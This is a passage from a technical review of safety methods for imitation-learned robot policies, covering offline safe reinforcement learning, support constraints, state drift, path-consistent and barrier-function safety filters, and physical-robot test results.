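| CarCircle | 0.65; 11.16 | 0.33; 0.53 | 0.72; 0.00 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.59; 1.58 | 0.23; 0.56 | 0.75; 0.23 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.36; 0.80 | 0.23; 0.43 | 0.29; 0.45 |
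| CarRun | 0.96; 1.88 | 0.96; 0.01 | 0.73; 0.20 |

Safe-DQL stayed under the cost limit on all 12 tasks, and on six of them it had the highest reward of any method that did so. Cloning only the safe data did well for such a simple method, meeting the limit on ten tasks, but its average reward was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for Safe-DQL. The comparison doesn't include Diffusion-QL without the cost penalty, so the penalty and the more expressive policy could each account for part of the improvement. The limit applies to average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have some dangerous episodes.

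Kushwaha and colleagues prove a bound on the true expected cost J_c of the policy that minimises this loss:

$$J_c\;\le\;\kappa+\varepsilon_c+\frac{\mathcal L_d(\pi_0)+2\eta B_r}{\lambda}+\Delta .$$

Here π₀ is a policy that meets the limit, B_r is the largest possible return, and Δ accounts for any difference between the dataset's states and the states where episodes begin. If rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.99 and η is 1, then B_r is 100, and λ must be at least 200 for the reward term to add at most 1 to the bound.

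The harder term to control is ε_c, the largest error of a cost critic over all states and actions, including those absent from the data. If the data contains no collisions, the critic may predict zero cost for them. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore rely on the cloning loss to discourage actions outside the data and on the cost penalty to discourage dangerous actions within it. With the penalty, a policy can learn to avoid the oncoming lane if the data includes some crashes there.

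### Doing better than the demonstrators

Support constraints also exclude actions that would be better than anything in the data. Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, call this problem support suboptimality. If A is an action chunk and R(A) its reward in the current state, a demonstrator is support-suboptimal when

$$\max_A R(A)\;-\max_{A\,\in\,\text{support}}R(A)\;>\;\delta$$

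for some positive δ. In other words, even the demonstrator's best attempt falls short of the best possible one. Demonstrators can also be inconsistent, but a policy can correct for that by imitating their better attempts.

Pfrommer and colleagues favour better attempts by multiplying each chunk's training loss by exp(αR), where R is the reward and α sets how strongly it counts. In theory, this weighting, like a KL penalty, cannot give density to an action that has none, so they also perturb the chunks with smooth random bumps, each lasting between a sixteenth and a quarter of the chunk. One version of the method executes the perturbed chunks to measure their rewards. Another scores them with a learned reward model and executes only the policy's own samples.

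They tested both on a simulated unicycle that had to reach a target. The demonstrator aimed for a constant speed and never braked on arrival. When the reward penalized arriving at speed, neither version learned to stop properly without the bumps. With large bumps, the version with the reward model reduced its final speed almost to zero. Over six reward functions, this version generally received 50% to 85% less negative reward than plain imitation, though negative reward here doesn't measure danger.

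Most safety engineers would want a robot to be able to brake, and a strict support constraint would have ruled out braking here. But the policy learned to brake by collecting new experience. Pfrommer and colleagues expect the reward model to overvalue some unfamiliar action chunks until the policy executes them, and in this simulator hitting a wall only sets the speed to zero. DOSER, by contrast, evaluates off-support actions from predictions alone.

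### Familiar actions, unfamiliar states

A policy can leave the data without ever taking an unusual action, so a support constraint on single actions doesn't guarantee that it stays near the data. Suppose each recorded steering action on a straight road moves the car sideways by a random amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 metres, independently of the other actions. After 100 steps, the recorded cars' sideways positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre. A policy that always moves 0.1 metres to the right takes an ordinary action every time, but after 100 steps the car is 10 metres off course, where no recorded car has been.

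Action chunks add a delay before the policy can respond. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran diffusion policies on a robot arm that executed six actions from each chunk of 16 before the policy used a new observation. At 33 milliseconds per action, that takes 0.2 seconds, during which a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres. Executing all 16 would take 0.53 seconds, and the hand would travel 53 centimetres. The robot's own errors can also build up until the next observation. Shorter chunks reduce the delay but give the policy more chances to switch between modes.

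*Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ada, Oztop and Ugur, 2024) describes an early response to unfamiliar states, dating from 2023, that tried to make the policy's network rely more on the state. It added a second output to the diffusion network to reconstruct the state while the usual output predicts the noise. In one toy problem, where the training data covered 0.25% of the possible states, an ordinary diffusion clone drew from the dataset's actions regardless of the state. The new network chose suitable actions in most unfamiliar states, although it kept only one of the two modes.

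In a maze with the data around the goal removed, the method scored 35.0 and Diffusion-QL scored 13.1. The standard deviations over five training runs were 28.2 and 15.3, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. State reconstruction can help when the pattern in the data also holds outside the data, as it did in the toy problem. If a ditch lies beyond the verge and no recorded car went that far, reconstructing the car's position won't reveal the ditch.

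Training a policy to be safer can also push it into unfamiliar states. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, start from a pretrained policy μ and known cost functions c_k for physical violations, such as poking an object with the gripper. They train towards

$$\pi^*(a|s)\;\propto\;\mu(a|s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k\lambda_k\,c_k(s,a)\Big).$$

This has the same form as the target of a KL penalty, but with known costs in place of a learned critic. When the full costs were applied at once, the policy drifted into states it couldn't handle and forgot its task. The training had no task reward that might have helped it recover. Raising the costs in stages avoided this. In theory, a stage that adds a fraction Δη of the full costs changes the policy by at most Δη times the range of the weighted total cost, measured in nats. With ten equal stages and a range of 5, each stage changes the policy by at most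 0.5 nats.

Wu and colleagues tested four pretrained policies on seven simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Depending on the policy, an average of 32% to 41% of runs had no constraint violations before the extra training, and 41% to 65% had none afterwards. Success rates also rose, but even the safest policy violated a constraint in about a third of its runs after the training.

### Slowing down along the planned path

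A safety filter checks or changes the robot's movements while the robot is running, using a description of what counts as dangerous. The filter needs no estimate of β. But if it pushes the robot somewhere the demonstrators never went, the policy may fail to continue the task. Römer and colleagues designed path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) to avoid this. PACS can slow or stop the robot but keeps it on the path the policy generated.

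PACS first turns the chunk into a smooth trajectory through all the planned positions, within the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. Then, up to a thousand times a second, it checks a plan that follows this trajectory for one more short step and then brakes to a halt along the same path. The check compares everywhere the robot could be during that plan with everywhere a nearby person could reach. If the plan passes, the robot takes the step; otherwise, it carries out the last braking plan that passed. Therefore, as long as the robot starts in a safe state, it always has a safe stop available.

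Suppose a hand is 0.5 metres from the gripper and can move at up to 2 metres per second. The robot would need 0.2 seconds to take one more step and stop, which would bring the gripper 0.15 metres closer to the hand. The hand could move 0.4 metres in that time. Together they could cover 0.55 metres, which is more than the gap, so the robot has to brake now. If the hand were 0.6 metres away, the robot could take another step first.

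This rule requires the robot to be stationary before any contact. For tasks that need contact, PACS instead limits the robot's kinetic energy at the moment of contact. The limits in the experiments were 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move, 0.014 joules for one that the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules for contact near the eye.

The guarantee holds only if the system tracks every relevant object with a known maximum error, no object exceeds its assumed speed or acceleration, and the robot follows its commands closely. It does not protect a person the sensors miss. PACS is designed for moving objects, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed or rarely moving obstacles to future work. The guarantee also does not cover other kinds of harm, such as putting the wrong object in someone's hand.

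In the experiments, a robot arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into a mouth. Each row of the table covers 30 runs with the filter and 30 without. SmolVLA is a flow-matching policy that also takes written instructions.

| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
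| Handover | Diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Every unfiltered run violated the safety rules at some point, and no filtered run did. A violation means that the robot could have hit the person too hard if the person had moved in the worst possible way, not that it injured or even touched anyone. In the feeding results in the table, the "person" was a printed face with a hole for the mouth. Römer and colleagues also fed a real person, but only as a demonstration.

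A reactive filter can move the arm off its path to avoid a person. The sorting policy succeeded in 43% of runs with this filter and 80% with PACS. On three simulated tasks, success averaged 4% with the reactive filter and about 70% with PACS. Plots of the sorting runs show that the reactive filter often pushed the arm outside the area covered by the demonstrations, where the policy struggled to recover. Since both filters ran on the same policy, this is good evidence that state drift matters in practice.

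### Going around an obstacle

The reactive filter in that comparison uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of danger. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-\alpha h .$$

If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. The rule limits only the speed of approach, so the robot can still move sideways around the obstacle.

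*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applies such a filter to the whole arm and any object it holds, while an earlier filter, VLSA, protects only the end of the arm. The paper tests its filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, using π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
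| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 with VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Both filters raised the overall success rate, whereas the reactive filter in Römer and colleagues' tests lowered it. The obstacles probably explain much of the difference. A robot that waits for a person's hand to move away can then finish its planned movement, but if a fixed obstacle on a table blocks the policy's path, the robot needs a detour.

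Detours can still cause the policy to fail. In the tasks that varied the target object, VLPSA lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the rate of success without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues describe runs in which the filter moved the arm off its path and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

VLPSA's guarantee assumes that its map never underestimates the size of an obstacle, that a held object doesn't slip far, and that the arm follows the commanded speeds. Collisions still occurred in 8.8% of the simulated runs. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute them to obstacles the cameras never saw, slipping objects and flaws in how the simulator handles contact. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a different filter, tested with moving hazards, reduced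 the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and left overall success almost unchanged.

A policy's safety rate means little without its success rate. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) tests ways to make π0.5 safer on a simulated task in which a robot moves a bottle past an obstacle. Starting the sampler near the arm's current position raised the share of safe steps from 78% to 94%, but the robot never completed the task in 30 attempts. With one version of the paper's safeguard, every step was safe, and the robot completed the task in 8 of 30 attempts, compared with 13 for the original policy. That version took 1.8 seconds to generate each chunk of actions, up from 0.07.

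### Tests on physical robots

There is still little evidence from physical robots. In the largest of these tests, PACS had no violations in 120 filtered runs. On statistics alone, that result rules out a violation rate above about 2.5% per run with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

In a 2026 physical test, Wu and colleagues trained robots to pour water, insert a nail, move an egg and fit a heat sink to a graphics card. They report that their extra training raised the share of safe runs by 36.0% and task progress by 36.8%, but they recommend treating the method as a way to reduce risk, not as a formal guarantee. In another test that year, Wilkinson and colleagues ran VLPSA on a robot arm in a cluttered scene, and again while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm avoided them and completed its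 tasks, but these demonstrations don't give a collision rate.

Longer tests often measure something other than safety. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes tests that count human interventions over runs that typically last an hour. An intervention occurs when the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. A robot that gets stuck harmlessly therefore counts against the policy, but one that scrapes a table and carries on does not.

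The physical tests of PACS and VLPSA also don't record whether the policy's action was off-support when a filter intervened. The filter might have stopped a rare sample between two modes, or a movement the demonstrators routinely made when nobody was in the way. Better cloning could make the rare sample less likely, but would reproduce the routine movement even more faithfully.
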